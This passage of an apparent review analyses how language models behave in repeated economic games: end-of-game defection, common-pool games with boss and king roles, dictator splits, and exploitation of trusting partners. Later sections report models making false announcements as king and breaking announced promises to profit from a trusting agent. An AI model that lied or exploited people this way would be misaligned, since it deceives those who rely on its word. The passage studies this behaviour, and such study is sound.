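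The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices. The row for people contains the figures from the human experiment.

| Player | 1 round, fixed | 1 round, dice | 2 rounds, fixed | 2 on average, dice | 4 rounds, fixed | 4 on average, dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| All six models | 16.2 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 24.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
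| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the longest games, people cooperated 16 percentage points more when dice decided the ending than when they knew which round was last. The models cooperated 14 points more on average, but the uncertain ending can't explain their gap, because it was at least as large in one-round games, where the ending is certain. The first two columns both describe a one-round game with the same incentives, since a continuation probability of zero means exactly one round. People behaved the same way in both versions, while the models cooperated 17 points more in the dice version.

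Almost all of that 17-point gap comes from the two Claude models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future in the prompt triggers cooperation even when there are no future rounds. Carry-over from longer games can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect record, because half of its one-round dice games came at the start of a session.

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in games of fixed length, as backward induction predicts. However, they defected just as reliably when each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another, which gives a selfish player good reason to cooperate if the partner might reciprocate. A known last round therefore can't explain their defection, and they may have treated each round as if it were the only one.

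GPT-4o cooperated more in longer games of known length, going from 22% in one round to 47% in four. This rise could come from a player that cooperates early and defects at the end, or from one that grows more cooperative once its partner has cooperated. Zheng and colleagues report only averages over whole games, which can't separate the two. Small differences between conditions also mean little, since each model made only 32 choices in a one-round condition.

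### "At least" or "exactly" ten rounds

Pal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on when defection begins. They had five models play ten-round games. In one treatment the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, and in the other it said exactly ten. Each model played the four others and a copy of itself, for 15 pairings in total, and every prompt included the full record of the game so far.

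All the models cooperated throughout when they were told the game would last "at least" ten rounds. When they were told it would last "exactly" ten, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in every round of every game. GPT-5 cooperated with every partner for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

GPT-5 timed its defection correctly for most of its partners. With the payoffs from Pal and colleagues' main experiment (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player whose partner cooperates until the player defects earns 30 points by always cooperating and 32 by defecting only in round ten. Defecting in rounds nine and ten earns 30, because the partner retaliates in round ten.

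When GPT-5 played against a copy of itself, both copies first defected in round ten and finished with 28 points each. Either could have earned 30 by defecting one round earlier. At least in these games, GPT-5 took the first step of backward induction but not the second. People settle on similar threshold strategies with practice, but GPT-5 had no memory of earlier games.

The other four models' behavior is harder to explain. Kreps and colleagues showed that doubt about the partner's selfishness can make cooperation worthwhile in rounds one to nine. It can't do so in round ten. Pal and colleagues make the same point when they call the lack of defection in the last round remarkable.

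The prompt may be part of the reason. In Pal and colleagues' basic wording, a model's reward is its total number of points, but there is no instruction to maximise that number. The model must also answer with a single letter and no explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering has no chance to work out what the last round implies. If both players have chosen the same letter for nine rounds, the obvious continuation of the text is to choose it again in the tenth.

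If the four models cooperated with a cooperating partner in the last round because they cared about that partner, these payoffs imply that they valued the partner's points at least two thirds as much as their own. GPT-4o's other choices don't fit that much concern. When Pal and colleagues asked it to respond to each possible outcome of a previous round, it cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after everything else, including mutual defection. A player that cared this much would have little reason to retaliate permanently, because that keeps both players at 1 point a round. Claude Sonnet 4 is a less clear case. It defected only after a partner had exploited it and returned to cooperation after mutual defection, which a player with moderate concern for its partner might also do to discourage exploitation.

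Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic, so the results show what each model does with one prompt. A different wording might change the pattern completely.

### The same record with two different futures

By the last round of a game, each pair of players has a different history, which affects what they do. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scripting the histories. It tested 21 open-weight models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, from seven model families at three stages of training. Each model received either no record or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of a scripted pattern, such as one in which everyone cooperated or one in which only the model's partners did. The model then made a single choice for round 41.

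One version of the prompt described round 41 as the last, and the other gave a 99% chance of another round. The next table shows the results, averaged over all models and records. The figures are percentages of cooperative choices, except in the traveler's dilemma, where they are the average claim, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest claim allowed and 100 is the highest.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Last round | 99% chance of another | Difference |
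|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 |
| Common pool | Take little | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 |
| Donation | Pay so that two others gain | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.0 |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 72.9 | 75.1 | +2.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 |
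| Trust | Invest, or send money back | 73.9 | 75.4 | +1.5 |

Only the differences for the common pool and the traveler's dilemma are large compared with the variation between model families. Some of the other games shouldn't produce much of an end effect anyway. In the assurance game, joining is worthwhile even in a single round if enough others join, and in the volunteer's dilemma, volunteering is worthwhile if nobody else does.

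In the public goods and donation games, by contrast, defecting always earns more in a single round, so a selfish player should defect when it knows the round is the last. The models still cooperated about as often as they did when more rounds were to follow.

Taking more is also the better choice in a single round of the common-pool game, but in this game the models did show restraint more often when another round was likely, by 25 points in the models with the most training. Liu and colleagues used a version without a regrowing stock, so what players take in one round doesn't affect how much is available in the next. The models may still have acted as if the resource had to last.

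In the traveler's dilemma, high claims are best for the pair, but each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. A selfish player should therefore claim less in a known last round, but the models claimed less when they expected to continue.

This reversal may come from the other changes in the prompt. The continuing version also told the models that their actions would be visible in future rounds and that their goal was to maximise long-run points. A model told to maximise points may be quicker to undercut its partner. The same two additions could have caused some or all of the extra restraint in the common-pool game, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the endpoint. An experiment that did would give both versions the same goal and the same statement about visibility.

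The high cooperation rates in the last-round column aren't good evidence of concern either. Liu and colleagues ran a further public goods test on the models with at least some post-training, using records from real games that they either showed or hid. When they told these models it was the last round and hid the record, the models contributed about half the time, as they would by choosing at random.

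Showing models the record of past rounds lowered their contributions in the announced last round by 16 points at the earlier post-training stage and by 12 at the later one, but results varied so much across model families that neither figure is precise. In the last round, past rounds don't matter to a selfish player or to one who puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs, because they don't change how a contribution affects anyone's payoff. If the effect is real, the models were either responding to how others had behaved or simply continuing the pattern in the record.

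### A last round that nobody announced

An endpoint can only influence players who know about it, and the first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* overlooked this. Seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, played 400 prisoner's dilemmas of 15 rounds each and could message each other. The prompt showed only the current round number, but the paper compared the models' cooperation with backward induction from round 15, which made them look irrational or unusually kind. The corrected version treats the game's length as unknown to the players, and in such a game a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate.

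The corrected paper describes a second error that made cooperation appear to fall during the game. The software limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In the raw data, cooperation dropped to 76%, which a reader could easily mistake for the decline in cooperation that people show near a known end. Among the real replies, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

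One of the two mistakes makes ordinary cooperation look like a failure to think ahead, and the other makes a technical fault look like strategic defection. Telling whether a game has an end effect requires knowing both what the prompt said about the game's length and what the models actually answered in the last round.

### Which models react to the end?

In these experiments, only GPT-5 showed a clear end effect, cooperating until the last round and then defecting. No model showed the pattern that backward induction would produce, which is cooperating when the length is uncertain and defecting from round one when it is known. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their play in a known last round. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 cooperated too rarely in the dice experiment to show an end effect. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3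 are inconclusive.

These labels depend heavily on the set-up, as results for GPT-4o show. It cooperated in the tenth round of every game that Pal and colleagues ran, but only 22% of the time when Zheng and colleagues told it that the game would last one round. The payoffs don't explain the difference. To prefer cooperating with a cooperator in a last round, a player must give the other player's payoff at least 0.67 times the weight of its own in the first experiment and 0.64 times in the second. The experiments also differed in other ways. Zheng and colleagues asked for a reason before each choice and mentioned money, and their one-round games had no earlier rounds of cooperation.

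A history of mutual cooperation may matter for newer models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash can evidently recognise that defection earns more points when no rounds follow, given how they played the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. Those games don't show whether the models would also defect after nine rounds of mutual cooperation and without being told to maximise their points.

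## What does an agent do when it holds power over the others?

Unequal power can remove the threat of retaliation long before the last round. The main experiment that gives language models such power takes its rules from an earlier experiment with people.

### Bosses and kings among people

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 people at two American universities into groups of four. Each group played a single game, once, for money. In the common-pool version, the group starts with a shared pool of $120. A player who takes $3 from the pool keeps only $1 of it, and the four players split whatever remains equally and at full value. Each player therefore earns

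own take / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4.

Each dollar left in the pool earns every player 25 cents. A player who takes a dollar gets 33 cents from it, and the others get nothing. Taking a dollar therefore earns the taker about 8 cents more than leaving it, and costs each of the other three players 25 cents. Selfish players take as much as they can, although the group earns $120 if nobody takes anything and only $40 if the players empty the pool.

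Cox and colleagues compared three distributions of power. In the equal-power game, all four players decided at the same time, and each could take up to $30. In the boss game, three "workers" decided first, and the boss saw their choices before deciding under the same $30 limit. In the king game, three "peasants" decided first, and the king could then take everything they had left.

Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals or groups with a boss. Having a boss made no significant difference to what a group earned from the common pool. Kings and peasants both contributed to the loss, because both took more than equals did. On average, each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 he or she could have taken.

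A second version of each game had the same possible payoffs, but each player started with $10 and could put some of it into a group fund, where it tripled. The king could then take what the peasants had contributed. On a scale that makes the two versions comparable, kings took an average of $0.63 from the contributed fund and $18.16 from the common pool. A fixed weight on others' payoffs can't explain this gap, because both versions offered the same payoffs. Cox and colleagues attribute it to reciprocity, since peasants who contribute to a fund have given the king something, while peasants who take from a common pool have left the king less than there was at the start.

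### Twelve rounds with a language model as king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turns the common-pool games into SovSim, a simulation for language models. The payoff formula and the limits are the same, but the game lasts twelve rounds, which the prompts call months. Whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and nobody earns anything more.

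All four players in a run are copies of the same model. Borah tested eleven models and ran each one five times in each condition. Every month, each player receives a prompt with the pool size, the history and the number of months remaining, and must give its reasoning and then an amount. Bosses and kings also see what the others have just taken.

The printed prompts contain the payoff formula but, unlike those in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, don't tell the models to maximise anything. They also omit the rule that a pool below $12 collapses. A king that leaves $9 therefore has reason to expect $18 the next month, but the game is already over.

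### What a selfish king would do

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each every month, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and the king earns $15/3 + $60/4 = $20 that month. Taking one more dollar would earn the king another 8 cents now, but it would make next month's pool $2 smaller, which would cost the king at least 50 cents. Even a completely selfish king should therefore leave $60 in each of the first eleven months.

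In the twelfth month there is nothing to save for. If the king takes all $75, it earns 25 instead of 20, and each peasant earns 5 instead of 20. The king gains 5 and the peasants lose 45 in total. A king that puts a weight of more than 5/45, or 1/9, on the peasants' payoff would do better to take nothing.

A weight of 1/9 is far below the 2/3 needed to cooperate with a cooperator in the last round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, because the king could spare the others a large loss by giving up little. So taking everything is much stronger evidence of selfishness than defecting in the last round of that game.

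The king's choices in earlier months can also be informative. Since the pool never exceeds $120, leaving more than $60 does not increase the next month's stock. If the peasants take $12 each and leave $84, a selfish king takes $24, while a king with a weight above 1/9 takes nothing.

However, a selfish king might take less than $24 to avoid provoking the peasants, who can together take $90 of a full pool. That would leave the king at most $30 and prevent the pool from recovering to $120 by the next month. The king is safe from any response only in month twelve.

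### How long the pools lasted

Among equals, the pool lasted all twelve months in 52 of 55 runs, and o4-mini accounted for the three failures. It lasted in 36 runs with a boss and in 15 with a king. In a fourth condition, the king also announced the size of the pool to the peasants, and the pool lasted in only 7 runs.

The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve months. "Share taken" is the percentage the king took of what the peasants had left, averaged over the months played.

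| Model | Boss: lasted | King: lasted | King: months played | King: share taken | Announcing king: lasted | Announcing king: share taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 29.7 | 60 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 0 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 60 | 11.4 | 26.4 | 60 | 29.9 |
| o3 | 40 | 40 | 7.2 | 41.9 | 20 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0 | 3.8 | 37.5 | 0 | 59.2 |
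| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 87.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40 | 0 | 2.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 100.0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 90.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 0 | 95.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |

The limit on the boss made a big difference for some models. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B kept the pool going for twelve months in every run with a boss, but when they played the king, they took everything in the first month.

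In the boss game, the pool can survive even if the boss takes its full $30, as long as the workers take little, so survival isn't evidence that the boss showed restraint. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every month, while its workers took about $9 each. At those amounts, $63 remains and the pool refills, but the boss earns 25.75 a month and each worker 18.75. If the boss had also taken $9, it would have earned 1.75 less a month and each worker would have earned 5.25 more.

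A low share doesn't prove generosity either. Gemini 3.1 Flash's kings took the smallest share in the king game, but their peasants took more than $15 each in every month when the pool was full. That left little for the king to take if the pool was to refill.

The survival figures also don't reflect what happens at the very end. Four equal copies of Llama 3.3 70B earned exactly $920 between them in every run. That matches eleven months in which they take $60 in total, followed by one in which each takes the maximum of $30. The pool is then empty, yet Borah counts these runs as having survived.

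The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted the models to act out a story about a greedy ruler, so Borah repeated the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o still kept the pool going in all five runs, with its most powerful agent taking 30.0% of what remained. GPT-4o-mini still failed in all five, with its most powerful agent taking 98.3%. The labels therefore don't explain these two models' results, but they could still matter for models whose results fall between these extremes.

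The results in the middle of the table are uncertain because each condition had only five runs. DeepSeek-V3.2's 60%, for example, is three runs out of five. Borah also used the setting that makes output nearly deterministic, so the five runs can be little more than repeats of one run. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's king game failed in one run out of five at each of the two highest settings, while GPT-4o-mini's failed every time.

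### Why the pools collapsed

A king that empties the pool in the first month hurts its own interests. In the example above, it earns 25 by taking everything at once, compared with 245 over twelve months under the selfish plan. An early collapse is therefore as much a sign of poor planning or distrust as of selfishness.

GPT-4o-mini planned badly as king. In one run, the peasants left $78 in the pool. The king calculated that taking $78, $75 or $72 would give it a payoff of 26, 25.75 or 25.50, and chose $72 because this left "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration". Only $6 remained, which would have grown to just $12 even without the collapse rule. The prompt may have encouraged this short-term view by labelling the formula "Your Payoff This Month".

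Llama 3.3 70B's players failed to adjust. In the first month, the peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, so the next pool was only $30. The peasants then took $9 each, which they described as a balanced choice, leaving only $3. The king took nothing that month, so its average share was 40%, even though it had taken 80% in the first month, when the pool was much larger.

In other runs, some peasants played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 argued that the king would take whatever they left, so they should take the full $30 themselves. One o4-mini peasant cited backward induction. The argument is sound for the last month but too pessimistic for earlier ones, when a selfish king with any foresight would want to leave stock to regrow. Acting on it can also cause the depletion the peasants expect, because once three of them have taken $90 of the $120, the pool shrinks to $60 even if the king takes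 nothing.

To find out whether the models lacked the necessary skills, Borah gave six of them separate 50-question tests. All six scored between 92% and 96% on choosing between taking the maximum now and harvesting sustainably for a higher total. They were also nearly perfect at calculating the next month's pool. GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable amount when a question asked for one, but it never kept a pool from collapsing under a king.

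Skill therefore didn't predict survival in the king game, partly because the models all passed the skill test with scores too similar to explain why some failed later. The test questions also pointed to the problem the model had to solve, while in the game it had to notice for itself that this month's take would affect later months.

Borah found that the king's share predicted survival much better, with a correlation of −0.86 across the eleven models. That isn't surprising, because a king that takes nearly everything empties the pool by definition. The correlation doesn't show why the king took so much.

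### What the surviving kings did in the last month

The surviving runs of GPT-4o and o3 are more informative about motives. The kings in these runs took little in the early months and a large share in the last month, which is roughly what a selfish king should do.

GPT-4o's kings took about $20 a month through month eleven, then about $75 in month twelve. In month eleven, one king wrote that it should keep the pool high because another month was still to come. In month twelve, the same king wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and that its goal was to maximise its own payoff for the month. Every last-month explanation from GPT-4o that Borah examined in this game made a similar point.

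If the peasants leave $84, a king that takes it all earns 28 instead of 21, and the peasants lose 63 in total. A king that understands this and takes nearly everything gives their payoff no more than about 1/9 the weight of its own.

This changes how to read GPT-4o's last-round cooperation in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. A player with enough concern for others to cooperate there would have taken nothing as king in month twelve. So either GPT-4o's concern varies greatly between settings, or its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had another cause. SovSim's prompts state that no months remain and require reasoning before the answer, which Pal and colleagues didn't allow. GPT-4o may therefore have taken the end of the game into account in SovSim but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

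GPT-4o's peasants also wrote in month twelve that they should now maximise their payoff, which for a selfish peasant would mean taking $30. But their moves hardly changed. Across all five runs, they took more than their equal share of a sustainable harvest in only one move out of 180 (0.6%).

The o3 runs were less steady. The peasants took different amounts from month to month, the pool rose and fell, and only two of the five runs reached month twelve. In one opening month, the peasants left $69 and the king took $9, leaving exactly the $60 needed to refill the pool. The king described this as the best strategy for its own earnings over the whole game. As boss, o3 once took only $9 when it could have taken $30, explaining that a larger take might lead the workers to take more. o3 justified both of these seemingly considerate choices by its own future earnings.

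Two human annotators labelled 360 such explanations from six models as prosocial or individualistic. They rated 90% of the explanations from GPT-4o's kings as prosocial, and 78% of those from o3's kings. A selfish king also has reason to argue for preserving the pool, so a prosocial label on an explanation from an early month is weak evidence of why the king held back. The percentages are also rough. Borah reports sampling ten explanations per model, role and condition, but a sample of ten cannot produce a figure such as 78%.

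### A king that announces the size of the pool

In the fourth condition, only the king sees the true size of the pool. It announces a figure, the peasants decide how much to take, and the king then takes what it wants. Borah checked 115 announcements by six models and found that 108 were false. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B never announced the true figure. The o3 kings announced it in 4 of 43 months and the o4-mini kings in 3 of 6.

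These numbers don't show how often the models would lie unprompted, because the prompt told the king that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value" and then asked it to explain its strategy for the announcement. The peasants also knew the figure might be false, and their instructions said the pool was worth $120. One o3 peasant noticed the discrepancy in the first month.

Most kings understated the pool, which should make peasants take less and leave more for the king, but also helps preserve the pool. In one run, an o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120. The peasants left $60, and the king took none of it, arguing that the pool would be worth more to it later. The o3 kings made false announcements 91% of the time but took a smaller share than any other model's kings in this condition. GPT-4o-mini's kings overstated the pool instead. One announced $150, which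 is more than the pool can ever hold.

Being able to make announcements led GPT-4o to take more as king. In the first month of one run without announcements, it took none of the $84 the peasants had left. In one run with announcements, it took $60 of $93. A selfish king would have taken $33 and kept the pool full, so better calculation of its own interests can't explain the change. Borah suggests that the option to deceive leads a model to treat the situation as a contest.

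Across the six models, announcements made the division less equal and raised the king's share by about 9 percentage points. The pool lasted 0.7 months less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Are the models' kings like human ones?

Borah concludes that GPT-4o comes closest to human kings, because it took an average of $17.40 in the first month and people took $18.16. This comparison probably rests on a misreading of the human figures.

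In the original study, each human peasant left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could take. The three peasants together took about $50 of the $120 pool, so the king could take about $70. Borah's comparison gives $13.41 as the total left in the pool before the king moves, which is impossible because the peasants would leave $30 even if they each took the maximum.

Cox and colleagues plot the kings' choices on the same scale, as 30 minus the amount taken, so a king that takes $18.16 more than the ordinary limit of $30 appears as −18.16. The human kings therefore most likely took about $48. The paper's text gives the amount as $18.16, which leaves some doubt, but $48 fits better with the paper's other findings. It implies average group earnings of about $55, which is close enough to the minimum of $40 to justify speaking of a tragedy of the commons. Taking $18.16 would imply average group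 earnings of about $75.

The next table applies the same correction to the models' first month.

| King | Peasants left | King took | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $84.00 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | $60.60 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73.20 | $25.80 | 35% |
| People (one round only) | about $70 | about $48 | about 69% |
| o4-mini | $39.00 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75.00 | $60.00 | 80% |
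| GPT-4o-mini | $75.60 | $72.60 | 96% |

On these figures, GPT-4o took a far smaller share than people did, but the comparison is unfair to people because they played only one round, while the models had eleven more to save for. The closest match to the human game is month twelve, the final round. GPT-4o's kings took about $75 that month, more than the average human king, although its players had by then shared a long history of restraint.

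### Players with different stakes

Players can also be unequal because some have more to gain, even if all of them may do the same things. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Gemini Pro. In one of their games, agents choose quantities of a good, and the price of each unit equals the total quantity that they all choose. An agent's payoff is

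own quantity × (own valuation − total quantity),

where the valuation is what one unit is worth to that agent. If everyone buys less, the price falls and everyone can be better off, but each agent gains by buying a little more than the others. The agents don't know each other's valuations and tend to assume that they are the same as their own.

Yao and colleagues describe an agent's choices as a balance of its own payoff, a weight on the others' payoff, and a penalty for choosing a different quantity from the others. In their model, agents match each other's quantities until the loss from doing so passes a certain limit, then stop matching altogether. Play therefore stays symmetric unless the agents' valuations differ widely, in which case this form of cooperation ends.

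An agent with valuation b gives up a payoff of (b − 3y)² / 4 when it matches its partner's quantity y instead of choosing its own best quantity. If the partner chooses 0.25, the cooperative amount when both agents have a valuation of 1, this loss grows quickly with the agent's valuation. It is about 0.02 at a valuation of 1 and 0.05 at 1.2. At a valuation of 2, it is 0.39, about half of what the agent could earn.

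In this model, the weight on the others' payoff measures how useful cooperation still is, rather than terminal concern for the others. Yao and colleagues found that it approaches 1 between similar agents, but shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds remaining and drops to nearly zero after a partner deviates. An agent that cared about its partner for the partner's own sake would have no reason to care less as the end approached.

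Yao and colleagues derived the model's rules from the agents' written reasoning and then fitted them to the agents' moves, so a good fit partly reflects how the model was built. In their other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt explained that everyone would gain from lower bids and told agents how to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Without that advice, agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds adjusted their moves slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they started.

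### Total power and no future

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The game then ends, so the dictator faces no retaliation or later rounds and has no strategic reason to share.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave this task to eight models, most of them small or old by now: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten versions of the question, asked each up to ten times, and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

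Most models usually split the money equally. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite. When models split the money unequally, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama did so often. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did.

A fixed weight on the other player's payoff doesn't easily explain an equal split. Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar, so a player with a weight below 1 keeps everything and a player with a weight above 1 gives everything away. At a weight of exactly 1, every division is equally good. The models' choice of half looks more like a rule of fairness, which they could have learned from the many texts that recommend sharing equally. Einwiller and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no self-interest to begin with, in which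 case giving money away would not be a sacrifice.

In the last month of SovSim, the others gain nine dollars for every dollar of payoff that the king gives up, whereas in the dictator game the recipient gains only one. GPT-4o's kings still took most of the pool, while most of the dictators gave away half. No model took part in both experiments, so the difference may lie in the models or in the task. SovSim gives the king a formula for its own payoff, which encourages calculation, whereas the dictator game asks how to divide money between two people, which almost suggests an even split.

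Small changes to the dictator game's wording also changed the result. DeepSeek's chatbot system prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. Gemini gave away far more when the question used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split across nearly all the amounts and units, so at least for them, the equal split is a stable response to this particular question.

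## Do stronger models take advantage of weaker or more trusting partners?

The rules gave the kings in SovSim their advantage. When the rules are the same for both players, a model can still earn more than its partner because it plays better or because the partner is too trusting.

An early experiment, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the models did. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run.

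Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the program defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time even when the program almost never defected, which Fontana and colleagues call exploitative. But it cooperated nearly 100% of the time when the program never defected. A model that exploits cooperative partners should have defected most in that condition, because a partner that always cooperates is the easiest to exploit.

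Grim trigger explains both results, and Fontana and colleagues found that it matched Llama 3's moves better than the other well-known strategies they compared. A grim-trigger player never cooperates again after its partner defects. Against a program that defects one time in ten, it cooperates in only about 10 of 100 rounds, because the first defection usually comes early. Its total cooperation therefore looks much like that of a player that exploits its partner.

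Llama 2 showed how a model can be exploited by accident. Against a program that always defected, it soon learned to defect as well. But when its prompt contained the whole game history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after about round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has a general preference for positive options and makes poor use of long prompts.

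### What unequal payoffs can mean

A model that regularly earns more than its partner may be exploiting it deliberately, by detecting a weakness and changing its play to profit from it. It may instead make the same payoff-seeking moves against everyone. Or the partner may be making mistakes that would lose points against any opponent. These explanations can be true together, but they call for different remedies. For example, giving the partner better information would fix its mistakes without any change to the stronger model.

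Payoffs alone can't show whether a stronger model took advantage of a weaker partner or the weaker model played badly. Comparing the stronger model's moves against the weaker model with its moves against a copy of itself shows whether it adapts to its partner. If it does, its private reasoning may show whether the partner's weakness was the reason. Pairing the weaker model with a fixed program shows how many points it loses through its own errors.

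A change in play doesn't by itself prove exploitation. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with strangers, but they may have been reacting to defectors they had met in the meantime.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

Agents that can make promises can also profit from trust by breaking them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Agents Lie*, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and an older model, Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing what they would do, and then made their actual choices in private. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own payout but didn't include the number of rounds.

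In the Diners game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who orders the cheap dish instead of the expensive one loses 3.8 and saves each of the other four 1.2. Everyone earns 3 if they all order cheap dishes and 2 if they all order expensive ones.

Five copies of Llama almost always ordered the cheap dish and had an average payoff of 2.99. Five copies of GPT or five copies of Claude ordered the expensive dish and averaged 2.00. The newer models did worse than Llama when playing with copies of themselves.

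The next table shows what happened when a single agent joined four copies of another model. The payoffs are from Shi and colleagues. The last two columns follow from those payoffs, because diners who split the bill can have different payoffs only if they order different things.

| Lone agent and majority | Lone agent announces | Lone agent's payoff | Majority's payoff | Lone agent ordered cheap | Majority ordered cheap |
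|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT | first | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| Llama among GPT | last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| Llama among Claude | first | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| Llama among Claude | last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | 1% |
| GPT among Llama | first | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66% | 97% |
| GPT among Llama | last | 6.31 | 1.82 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude among Llama | first | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11% | 92% |
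| Claude among Llama | last | 5.54 | 1.98 | 12% | 83% |

A lone Llama agent did badly in every case. With a Claude majority, it earned 0.02 a round if it announced first, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent could have earned 2.00 by always ordering the expensive dish.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama takes an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, the game theorist's term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Llama therefore loses out in every round by trusting what the others announce.

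This account fits the GPT majority fairly well. When Llama announced first, the GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements. They always ordered the expensive dish, so they must have falsely promised the cheap one 79% of the time, which gave Llama many chances to be misled.

Deception doesn't explain most of Llama's losses to the Claude majority. The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements. The other 86% of the time, they said they would order the expensive dish and then did. Most of them could have promised to order the cheap dish in at most 19% of rounds, yet Llama ordered it in 52%. Most of Llama's losses to them therefore came when they had told it the truth, and it lost more to them than to the GPT agents who kept lying.

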